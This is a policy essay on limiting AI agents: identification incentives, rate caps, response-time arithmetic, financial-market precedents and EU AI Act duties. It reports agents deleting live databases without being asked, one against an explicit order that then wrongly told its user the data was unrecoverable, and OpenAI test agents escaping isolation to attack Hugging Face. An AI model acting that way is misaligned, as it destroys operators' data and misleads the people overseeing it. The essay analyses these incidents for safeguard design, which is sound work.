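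Operators have a reason not to identify themselves, because identification makes them much easier to sue. Suppose an agent causes $100,000 of harm, and victims trace an unidentified operator in 10 per cent of cases and an identified one in 80 per cent. An operator can then expect to pay $10,000 if it hides and $80,000 if it identifies itself. To make the two equal, a court would have to reduce the identified operator's damages by 87.5 per cent, to $12,500. The operator would then have little reason to prevent the harm, and the victim would recover an eighth of the loss.

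The discount can be much smaller for a company that victims would probably find anyway. If they would trace it in 70 per cent of cases without an identifier, a 12.5 per cent discount is enough. Lighter liability might therefore persuade an established price-comparison company to identify its agents, but it is unlikely to persuade a small operator who expects to remain unknown. The law could instead raise the penalty for hiding to $800,000, but few small operators could pay it.

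### Who decides which agents get in

All of these measures give someone the power to exclude agents. When Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, it affected what Perplexity's users could read on a large part of the web. Gizmodo's *The War for the Web Has Begun* argues that Cloudflare had in effect made itself the judge of legitimate traffic. Amazon also has a commercial interest, because it shows advertising to the shoppers whose agents it wants to control. The digital rights organisation EFF welcomed the Ninth Circuit's ruling partly because large companies too often use computer-access law to intimidate smaller ones that make useful tools.

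Chan and colleagues warn that if banks and shops accept only agents from certified deployers, those deployers might log far more than necessary or ignore what users need. A farmer who wants an agent that works in Faroese may find that no certified deployer offers one. He could build his own from free software, but his bank would reject it. When people depend more heavily on a few deployers, one fault can also affect more of them at once.

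Free and open certification is one remedy. Chan and colleagues propose open-source software that adds identifiers to agents and suggest that independent bodies might have to certify them. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates for websites and has played a major part in spreading HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. The farmer's agent software could similarly request a certificate during installation and renew it automatically. The bank would recognise the certificate regardless of who deployed the agent.

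Suppose that, in the invented example, free certificates persuade the operators of 40,000 unidentified agents to join, and these agents cause harm as rarely as the others that identify themselves. They account for about four harms. The 10,000 agents that remain unidentified still cause the other 496, so total harm hardly changes. But one unidentified agent in 20 is now harmful, up from one in 100, and a cap that refuses all unidentified agents would exclude about 9,500 harmless ones, down from 49,500.

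That benefit shrinks if fraudsters get certificates too, and an automatic process makes this easy. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address. A similar certificate for agents would let a bank recognise an agent it had dealt with before, but would give it no reason to trust a new one. The certifier would also need money and technical support, which Chan and colleagues consider critical to the success of voluntary standards. If every bank demanded certificates from the same non-profit, that non-profit would itself become a gatekeeper, so several organisations should be able to issue them.

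### Limits short of refusal

A service provider doesn't have to choose between full access and none. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers first for services with high risks, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and for business use before personal use. Providers could set limits for other actions along these lines:

| What the agent wants to do | Without an identifier | With an identifier |
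|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's catalogue | 100 pages an hour | 1,000 pages an hour |
| Order spare parts | Up to €50, paid in advance | Up to the limit in its credential |
| Transfer money from a bank account | A person confirms each transfer | A person confirms large or unusual transfers |
| Order samples of a dangerous pathogen | Refused | Refused unless a known laboratory answers for the agent and a person confirms |

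The retired engineer can still buy a €30 filter under these rules, and the comparison company has a reason to identify its agent. But a provider that applies the limits in the middle column only to visitors it recognises as agents will miss agents that it mistakes for people. It should therefore apply those limits to every customer it doesn't know, human or not.

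## Actions too fast or too final to correct afterwards

Correcting an agent's mistakes afterwards works only if they add up slowly or if someone can undo most of them. An agent that has a valid identifier, belongs to a solvent company and leaves a complete log can still send out more money in an hour than anyone can get back.

### The timing test

A short formula estimates the loss that remains:

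unrecovered loss = rate of harm × response time × share that nobody can undo

The response time runs from the start of the harmful action until it stops, so it includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and shutting the agent down. Suppose a payment agent starts sending 10 wrong payments a second, at $500 each, and staff stop it after an hour. By then it has sent 36,000 payments worth $18 million. If the banks recover half of the money, the company loses $9 million.

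Suppose the company could not pay for more than $1 million of harm. To keep the amount at risk within that sum for the hour, it has to cap the agent at 2,000 payments. If staff can stop the agent sooner, the cap can be looser:

| Response time | At risk without a cap | Cap that keeps it within $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $18 million | 2,000 payments an hour |
| 15 minutes | $4.5 million | 8,000 an hour |
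| 5 minutes | $1.5 million | 24,000 an hour |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | $1 million | None needed at this speed |

The company can also start with the payment rate it needs and calculate how quickly it must be able to stop the agent. If it needs 5,000 payments an hour on a busy day, it has 24 minutes. OpenAI's targets for its internal alerts, 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to decide, would be too slow.

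The company should use the longest response time it can expect, because an average obscures rare long delays. If staff usually react in ten minutes but once sleep through an alert for eight hours, $144 million would be at risk without a cap. If the software restarts its payment count on the hour, an agent can send 2,000 payments just before 10:00 and 2,000 more just after. Counting over the preceding 60 minutes prevents this.

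A slow response can also increase the share of payments that nobody can undo. Suppose the bank can recall a payment only within ten minutes. If staff stop the agent and recall its payments within that time, the bank loses nothing. If they take an hour, they can recall only the last 6,000 payments, and the bank loses $15 million on the earlier ones.

### Fast, final, both or neither

Speed and irreversibility are separate problems, and an action can have either one without the other.

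| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | An agent moves 80,000 technical drawings to the wrong folders in a minute | An agent emails a supplier's confidential prices to 300 competitors in a minute |
| Slow | The workshop agent orders a few boxes of gloves too many each week | A forestry agent sends a crew to fell the wrong oaks, ten a day for three weeks |

Nobody could react in time to stop the agent that moves the drawings, but nobody needs to if the log lists every move. Software can then reverse them all, and the factory loses a morning of work. The gloves can be dealt with at the Friday review.

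Monitoring helps with the oaks because the harm is slow. A forester who visits every evening would lose at most one day's ten trees, while one who reads a monthly report would lose all the oaks. If losing ten trees is acceptable, the forester who visits daily could therefore drop a cap on how many trees the agent may schedule. If the wood contains one 600-year-old tree that people want to keep, a daily visit is not enough, and the agent should have no authority over that tree.

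The leaked prices are the hardest case. Stopping the agent after 30 seconds would halve the number of emails, but the supplier's closest competitor may have received the first one. The timing test works for harm that builds up steadily, but when one action does most of the damage, even a fast response comes too late to prevent it. A rate cap doesn't help either, since even one such email an hour is too many.

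A monitor can stop a single irreversible action only if it blocks the action before it happens, and even a blocking monitor will miss some cases. If the company can't tolerate an action happening even once, it has to withhold permission, require approval or find a way to make the action reversible.

### Deleted databases

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway.

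In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of an agent that deleted a customer's data without being asked to. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deleting the data was a reasonable step. It used a credential that gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers credentials limited to a single project. The same deletion on Railway's website would have taken effect only after 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which carried it out immediately.

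MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and halted business for some of the rental firms that use PocketOS. PocketOS could not undo the deletion itself, but Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The backups had only seemed to disappear, and Railway also keeps copies at other sites in case a data centre fails. Restoring the data did not recover the time the rental firms had lost.

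Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to cover backups and deletions made by programs. The agent is no more careful than before, but the same command can now be undone for two days.

In the Replit case of July 2025, an agent deleted live data despite an order to leave it alone. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to AI Eng Simplified's *It took 9 seconds. Three months of data gone* (2026). The agent told its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. After a deletion, people should ask the provider what is recoverable instead of relying on the agent.

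In March 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the entire live database of DataTalks.Club. AI Eng Simplified reports that the agent was trying to clean up duplicates it had created by mistake. Abdelwahab considers this typical of agents, which tend to continue after a mistake and may make things worse, whereas a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help. Three publicised incidents are too few to establish how often this happens, and people under pressure sometimes do the same.

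### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading offers better evidence on speed, because regulators have investigated its failures in detail. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. No AI agent was involved, but the firm had the same problem of stopping software that acts faster than people can follow.

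According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the problem began when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders for customer requests that had already been filled. The system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

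By the end, Knight had built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions at roughly $2.5 million a second, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It could reverse most of the trades by selling or buying back the shares, so it lost only about 7 per cent of the total. But the positions had grown so fast that this loss still left the firm short of capital.

Knight had several chances to notice the error. Between 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the market opened, senior staff saw the positions grow on a monitoring screen. But the screen showed only completed trades, lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits staff were supposed to watch.

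The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At the average pace, the positions would have exceeded that limit in under a second. Knight had automatic checks on orders, but most of them ran before the orders reached the faulty router, the program that split each customer order into smaller ones. The router then multiplied orders that had already passed those checks. A limit on the instructions a company gives an agent is similarly weak if the agent can turn one instruction into thousands of payments. The limit should apply where the payments leave the company.

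Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Disconnecting the system before investigating would have ended the losses sooner.

Knight bore most of the loss itself, and the SEC's penalty added only $12 million (SEC, 2013). The firm therefore had a strong incentive to install a working limit, but it hadn't realised that it lacked one. The case is a warning against assuming that a company will take enough care if it has to pay for its mistakes.

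### The crash of 2010 and the rules that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, prices of US shares and share-index futures fell sharply and largely recovered within little more than half an hour. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the futures and securities regulators, describes an automated program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures. The program set its selling speed by trading volume, regardless of price. As other programs traded the futures back and forth, volume rose, so the selling program sold faster.

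Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few moments earlier, but someone who had sold at half the earlier price had to accept the loss. Undoing transactions on this scale requires a cut-off, which will exclude some of the people harmed.

The futures stopped falling when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, points out that share prices had moved almost in step with the futures until then, but kept falling because the stock market had no such pause. CME was praising its own software, and one afternoon's trading isn't enough to rule out other explanations. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, though committee members warned that five seconds could be too short after major news. Nobody can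 investigate anything in five seconds, but the pause helps by giving other traders' orders time to arrive.

Over the next few years, regulators required both an audit trail and limits that apply before a trade. The investigation had shown why an audit trail was needed. CFTC and SEC staff published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after 12 days but took almost five months to produce the full account of one afternoon. The Consolidated Audit Trail now tracks each order from the customer to the final trade, including any changes along the way. Because firms have until the next morning to submit their records, investigators can use the trail to find out who traded but not to stop an order.

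The market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they trade. According to the SEC, brokers need controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight was the first firm that the SEC penalised under this rule, which had applied to it for more than a year before the error. In its reviews, Knight had mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the router failed.

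The exchanges also introduced price limits for individual shares, known as "limit up-limit down", with crashes like the one in 2010 in mind. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twentieth Amendment* (2020), these limits prevent trades outside a set price band. If one side of the market stays outside the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes and resumes with an auction (Moise, 2023). The 15-second wait gives a brief shortage of buyers or sellers time to pass, and the five-minute halt allows for a real change in what people think the share is worth.

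Broader circuit breakers halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent. An industry group, the MWCB Working Group, concluded that the halts of March 2020 appeared to calm the market without causing harm. That evidence is limited because nobody could observe the same days without halts.

### Five narrower limits

A company that can't rely on correcting an agent's action afterwards can use five narrower limits instead of banning the action or taking away the agent's tools. Each limit changes a different part of the timing test.

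| Limit | How it reduces the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | People can cancel the action before it takes effect | It doesn't help if nobody looks in time |
| Staged execution | A mistake affects only a small part at first | Some faults appear only at full scale |
| Backup | Lost data becomes recoverable | It can't retrieve money, secrets or felled trees |
| Approval of single actions | Nothing happens until a person agrees | People stop reading the requests |
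| Rate or spending ceiling | Harm builds up more slowly | One disastrous action may fit under the ceiling |

A delay should last longer than the longest period when nobody is watching. If an agent requests a deletion at 18:00 on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before the office opens. A 72-hour delay would give staff all of Monday to cancel it. The delay also has to apply to every route the agent has to the data, as PocketOS discovered.

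Staged execution can mean that a person reviews a set of changes before any of them takes effect, which Railway offers. It can also mean starting with a small batch. The payment company could release 100 payments, compare them with the invoices and only then send the rest, so that an early mistake would put $50,000 at risk. But the first stage has to resemble real use. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the trading programme that needed the code did not start until 1 August, so the early stages couldn't show how the servers would handle the new orders.

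Backups are the cheapest protection for data, as long as the agent's credential can't delete them. A company can still lose whatever was added since the last backup. If an agent destroys a database at 17:00 and the last backup is from midnight, the company loses 17 hours of bookings.

Approval is best for actions that are rare and final. The SEC found that a second technician's simple check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss. For an agent, the approval has to come through a system the agent can't operate, such as an app on a manager's phone. Otherwise the agent might confirm its own request.

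A ceiling should normally limit money as well as the number of actions. The cap of 2,000 payments an hour puts $1 million at risk if each payment is $500, but $100 million if each is $50,000. The ceiling should also count payments still waiting to go out. Some of Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders, so a trading group could have been within its limit even when its outstanding orders would push it over. Someone also has to test the ceiling against the agent itself, since the isolation of OpenAI's test agents failed in July 2026.

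### Too many approvals

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the requests piled up, so a deployer can keep approvals meaningful by asking for fewer of them.

Suppose an agent deletes 300 temporary files a day and asks to delete live data twice a year. A person who must approve every deletion would review about 110,000 requests a year, only two of which matter. If software automatically approves deleting the temporary files, the person reviews only those two. Whoever set up the storage has to specify which data is live because, as Abdelwahab notes, agents often don't understand the difference between live and test systems.

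### The cost of waiting

Delay can remove the reason for using an agent. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that automated trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds may make periods of stress worse. A rule that delayed every order by five minutes would lose the benefit in normal conditions to avoid harm during occasional periods of stress. The pauses for individual shares are conditional limits, so they don't affect normal trading.

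Agents can have different delays for different actions. If a security agent suspects that a laptop is infected, it can disconnect the laptop from the network immediately, because someone can reconnect it later. The agent should wait for approval before erasing the disk.

A few actions are both urgent and irreversible. An agent that floods a burning server room with extinguishing gas can't wait for a manager to approve it. The company can instead limit when the agent is able to release the gas, for example by making the valve open only if two separate smoke detectors have gone off. The agent can still act within seconds, but a mistake in its reasoning isn't enough to release the gas.

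### One cap, twenty agents

A cap on each agent does little to limit the total at risk. If a company runs 20 payment agents and each may send 2,000 payments an hour, together they can put $20 million at risk. This can happen without anyone intending it. A manager may start one agent for each of 20 branches, or one agent may start the others to finish its work sooner, which Chan and colleagues expect to be attractive when sub-agents are cheap and fast.

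The market access rule deals with the same problem by requiring limits on the total for each customer and for the broker itself. Knight had limits for some trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm. A bank could similarly count all payments from the company's account without needing to know which agent sent them or how many agents there are.

A limit on total payments is harder to enforce when the company has accounts at five banks, because each bank sees only its own share. The company then has to enforce the limit itself, for example by sending every payment through one system that tracks the total. If a parent agent passes its $1 million allowance to 20 sub-agents, that system must deduct each payment from the same $1 million, because copying the allowance into 20 credentials would let the sub-agents spend $20 million.

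Agent identifiers can help a bank add up one operator's payments across several accounts, but they won't help with a fraudster who opens 20 accounts under 20 names. The bank therefore has to give every new customer a low payment limit at first.

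## What current laws and standards require

A bank can cap a new customer's payments because it deals with the customer directly and can refuse the business. A job applicant can't set terms for the agent that reads her application, so usually no one can find out why it rejected her unless a law requires the evidence to be available.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law of this kind. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are wide enough to cover them.

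Most of the Act's duties on logs and monitoring apply only to "high-risk" systems, which it defines in two annexes. Annex III lists uses, such as filtering job applications or scoring credit. Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, in which AI may serve as a safety component. The workshop agent falls under neither, so the Act would not require the factory to keep any log of it.

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. For an agent, this is usually the developer. Anyone who uses the system at work is a "deployer", so the factory would count as one even if another company hosted its agent. People who use an agent privately, like the retired engineer, are not deployers.

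The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect six days before the first date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026.

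| Duty | What the AI Act requires | Who must comply | From | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Developer | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Record | Build logging into high-risk systems and explain it (Articles 12 and 13), and keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Developer; the company using the system must also keep logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The same |
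| Monitor | Watch a high-risk system and suspend it if it presents a risk (Article 26) | Company using the system | The same | The same |
| Report incidents | Notify the authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days (Article 73) | Developer | 2 August 2026, though probably with little effect before December 2027 | Depends on national law |
| Submit to audit | Cooperate with the authorities (Article 26 for the company using the system) | Both | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

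Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after these dates. If a developer lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could operate without the required logs for years, until its developer changes the design significantly. Developers often replace an agent's model several times a year, so the exemption will end much sooner if a new model counts as a significant change.

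The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which matters for machinery and for infrastructure such as waterworks. The European Parliament and Council explain that whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its developer gives it, and that software meant solely for efficiency or automation has no safety function. The start-up whose agent adjusts a town's chemical dosing might try to avoid the high-risk duties by selling the agent as a way to save chemicals.

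### Telling people that an agent is there

*Article 50* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design their systems so that people know by their first contact that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* names agents among the systems covered but excludes communication between machines.

If the workshop agent emails a sales clerk to discuss the price of a pump, the clerk must be told under Article 50 that software is writing. If the agent places the order on the supplier's website and no person reads it, the rule requires no disclosure, so it would probably not settle a European version of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Even where the rule applies, the clerk learns only that an AI system is involved, not which agent it is or who runs it.

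The EU's public database of high-risk systems lists products, so it can't distinguish one running agent from another. It also leaves out most of the companies that use these systems, because the European Commission's *Article 26* requires only public authorities and EU bodies to register as deployers.

A US proposal comes closer to a system of agent identifiers. According to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, Senator Mark Warner wants companies that offer agents to consumers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Unregistered agents would have no right to use the interfaces of platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Companies could register by vouching for themselves, and the FTC or an independent certifier would evaluate each submission within 180 days.

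In return, platforms could not unreasonably block registered agents. A platform that refused one would have to explain why, and the FTC could overrule it. Under such a law, Amazon could have insisted that Perplexity register, but it could not have blocked a registered agent simply because it wanted to. This is still a discussion draft, which Warner released for comment before formally introducing a bill.

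On 17 February 2026 the US standards institute NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open protocols and research on security and identity. NIST's paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* examines how well existing login standards suit agents that run continuously and use several systems in turn. A law firm's article on Mondaq lists the questions this raises, including how to limit an agent's permissions and how to end its access mid-task. Comments on the paper were due by 2 April. NIST intends its guidelines to be voluntary.

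### Keeping logs for six months

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the legal text, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and they must support monitoring by both the developer and the company that uses it.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. The Act doesn't specify whether a hiring agent's log entries must identify the running copy, the instruction or a sub-agent.

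Technical standards should eventually fill in these details. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, published before the Omnibus passed, found two relevant drafts and no finished standard. It also notes that Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-proof, and claims that a log someone could alter without detection has no value as evidence. Its author is developing a product that signs logs. The claim is too strong, because a matching record from a supplier or bank can confirm an unprotected log. However, a hiring agent's decisions may leave no second record.

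Article 13 requires developers to explain how their customers can collect and interpret the logs. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and their customers to keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". An employer that uses a recruitment agent through a website may control no logs, in which case the duty falls on the developer. Having a retention policy isn't enough. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says most mid-sized companies have retention rules but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

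The fine may be too low to deter the deletion of logs that would prove a larger liability. Suppose an employer with a turnover of €200 million faces €20 million in discrimination claims, which its logs would confirm. If it deletes the logs and the claims fail, it pays a fine of at most €15 million. A court might infer from the missing logs that the claims were true, but the employer could still be tempted to delete them.

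Warner's draft would give consumers a more direct right to ask for a record of their agent's actions, which the agent would have to keep in real time. This would help a traveller whose agent overspent, but not a hotel the agent failed to pay, because the hotel is not the agent's user.

### A duty to watch and to stop

Article 26 requires a company that uses a high-risk system to monitor it according to the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also sets a conditional limit on use. If the company has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities "without undue delay".

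The Act sets no response time for this. A weekly review might be enough for a hiring agent, but it would be useless for one that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first, another use listed in Annex III. Customers must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, so the developer has a good deal of influence over how closely they must watch. Developers must also monitor their systems after sale. The Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template for this and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

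The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is classified as a "systemic risk" under the rules for general-purpose models. If it is, the developer must manage the model's risks, including those from its use in agents, even if nobody has built a high-risk product with it.

The framework from Singapore's IMDA deals specifically with agents, but its advice on monitoring is voluntary. A company that ignores the advice faces no penalty under the framework, though it may be liable for the result under other laws.

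### Reporting incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires developers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of when they or, where applicable, their customer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

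Companies that use these systems must also report any serious incident they identify, immediately informing the developer first and then the authorities. The developer must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause.

The definition of a serious incident, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, also includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent can therefore qualify even if nobody is injured.

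Article 73 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. Article 73 therefore probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors badly gets more time. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and such a deadline would not have started until then. Article 73 would not have covered that breach anyway, because the agents were part of an internal test, not a high-risk product on the market.

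California and New York have passed laws that require AI model developers to report safety incidents. Biometric Update contrasts California's binding duties with a voluntary federal process. California gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting. Both laws apply to the developers of the models that agents run on, so an employer whose hiring agent discriminates has nothing to report under either.

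### Who checks from outside

An outside body must approve some high-risk products before sale, but among the uses listed in Annex III, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems. The developer of a hiring agent assesses its own compliance. It can also decide that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but it must still register the system and document its reasons, which a national authority may ask to see.

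Authorities can investigate an AI agent's decisions afterwards. National authorities supervise most agents, but the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developer if the same company or corporate group built both the agent and its underlying model. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. Companies outside that group that use the agent remain under national supervision, so investigating one bad decision may require two authorities to combine their evidence.

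California requires large developers to publish their approach to third-party assessment, but this does not oblige them to undergo an audit. In September 2026, 22 national and European leaders called for compulsory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with sufficient access. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign.

### Rules that set limits in advance

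The AI Act also bans some uses of AI outright, however good a company's records are. It bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A hiring agent may therefore rank applications if it keeps the required logs, but it may not judge from a video whether an applicant seems nervous. The highest fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing log.

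According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, from 2 December 2026 the Act also prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, with narrow exceptions, such as for authorities that investigate child abuse. It also covers other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards, which may include detecting abuse and correcting failures that users report. Monitoring can therefore keep a general image tool on the market, but not an app built to produce the banned material.

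Warner's draft has hard limits too. A consumer's agent could never use the data it obtains for advertising, even if the consumer agreed. The agent also could not pass its authority to another agent unless the consumer had specifically allowed it. The trading rules after 2010 go further by requiring brokers to have software that rejects any order above a preset limit.

### Four ways to bring about visibility

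A government that wants companies to identify their agents or keep logs can recommend a standard, make compliance a condition of access, offer lighter liability or order companies to comply.

Voluntary standards are the easiest to revise while the technology is changing, but they mainly attract companies that benefit from them, for instance because their customers ask for it. The article on Mondaq predicts that NIST's standards will become compulsory in effect, as regulators adopt them and courts treat them as evidence of reasonable care. This is somewhat plausible because judges need something to compare a company's conduct with, though law firms also sell advice on preparing for such rules. Biometric Update points out that standards can't decide who must follow them or what penalty applies, and that the World Bank has advised governments not to wait for them to mature.

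Conditions of access work faster than courts because an unregistered agent gets no service. They suit shopping and payments, where an agent needs a company to cooperate and that company has reason to be careful. However, Warner's threshold would leave out the parts supplier. A hiring agent may also need access only to the employer's own mailbox, so nobody is in a position to refuse it.

Lighter liability is useful for companies that expect to be sued. Under Warner's draft, a certified company would be presumed to have met its main duties, though an opponent could rebut this with evidence. This is better for victims than a fixed discount on damages, since someone with a good case could still recover the whole loss. The EU offers a smaller reward for signing its voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show compliance, while others may receive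 more requests for information.

A mandate is the only one of the four approaches that binds companies with nothing to gain from being visible, so it is the best choice for harms that victims can't detect, such as bias in hiring. But it needs inspectors and a clear technical standard, and the lack of both delayed the EU's duties for high-risk AI by 16 months for Annex III and by a year for Annex I. The approaches can also be combined. For example, a standard can define what a log entry contains, and a law can require employers to keep the log.

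### A hiring agent in 2028

Suppose a logistics company in Lyon starts using a recruitment agent in January 2028, just after a Dutch start-up launches it. The agent runs on an American company's model. It reads applications, sends applicants questions and recommends whom to interview. As in the earlier example, it processes applications from 100 younger and 100 equally qualified older applicants a month, and recommends 20 of the younger and 15 of the older.

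The start-up must make sure applicants know they are writing to software, and the company must tell them that it uses a high-risk system to help make the decision. A rejected applicant can't learn from either notice how the other applicants fared.

In early October, a 58-year-old applicant complains to the French authority. Nine months of records would give a statistical test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias. If the company and the start-up have kept only the legal minimum, the authority gets six months of records, covering about 600 applicants in each group, and the chance falls to about 63 per cent.

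Neither company has reported an incident. Unlawful age discrimination would count as one, but the 15-day reporting period starts only when somebody becomes aware of it. The articles on logs and monitoring don't specify how often anyone must test for bias. The Omnibus removed one obstacle to such tests by letting companies that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as information about disability, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. This permission doesn't require them to test for it.

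| What the authority wants to know | Could it find out? |
|---|---|
| Which product is this, and who built it? | Yes, from the company and the EU database |
| Which other private employers use it? | Not from the database; it would have to ask the start-up |
| Did applicants know about the agent? | Yes, from the messages and notices |
| Who was responsible for oversight? | Yes, if the company kept evidence of the assignment |
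| What did the agent recommend last month? | Yes, if the log records individual recommendations |
| What did it recommend in February? | Only if someone kept the log beyond six months |
| Did a sub-agent sort the applications first? | Perhaps, since Article 12 doesn't require a separate entry for it |
| Has anyone altered the log? | Not reliably, unless someone protected it or kept a second record |
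| Did the recruiter consider each case or accept every recommendation unread? | Usually not from the system's log |

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* addresses the last question in the table. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or nominal oversight. The Lyon log might show that a recruiter confirmed 170 rejections in four minutes, which would suggest that she barely reviewed them. But if she had left the window open all afternoon, the log would suggest a careful review whether or not she had done one.

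EU data protection law generally requires a person to take part in decisions that affect someone as much as hiring does, and the gaps in the table are a good reason to keep that limit. The company should also record how often its recruiter overrules the agent, because a recruiter who never overrules it may not be reading the applications.

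## Using observed behaviour to set limits later

A recruiter in Lyon still has to take part in every hiring decision, partly because nobody can tell from the records what the agent would do without her. Better records could show where such a limit is unnecessary and where one is missing. Some researchers and developers therefore propose first observing agents at work, then setting limits where the agents cause harm.

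Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to link data on how people use AI to data on incidents, and both to specific safeguards. They compare this with the work of the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors medicines in use and can add a warning label or, in extreme cases, take a drug off the market. But drugs reach patients only after trials, so the comparison supports adding observation to earlier limits rather than replacing them. Stein and colleagues also note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, so merely counting incidents probably achieves little.

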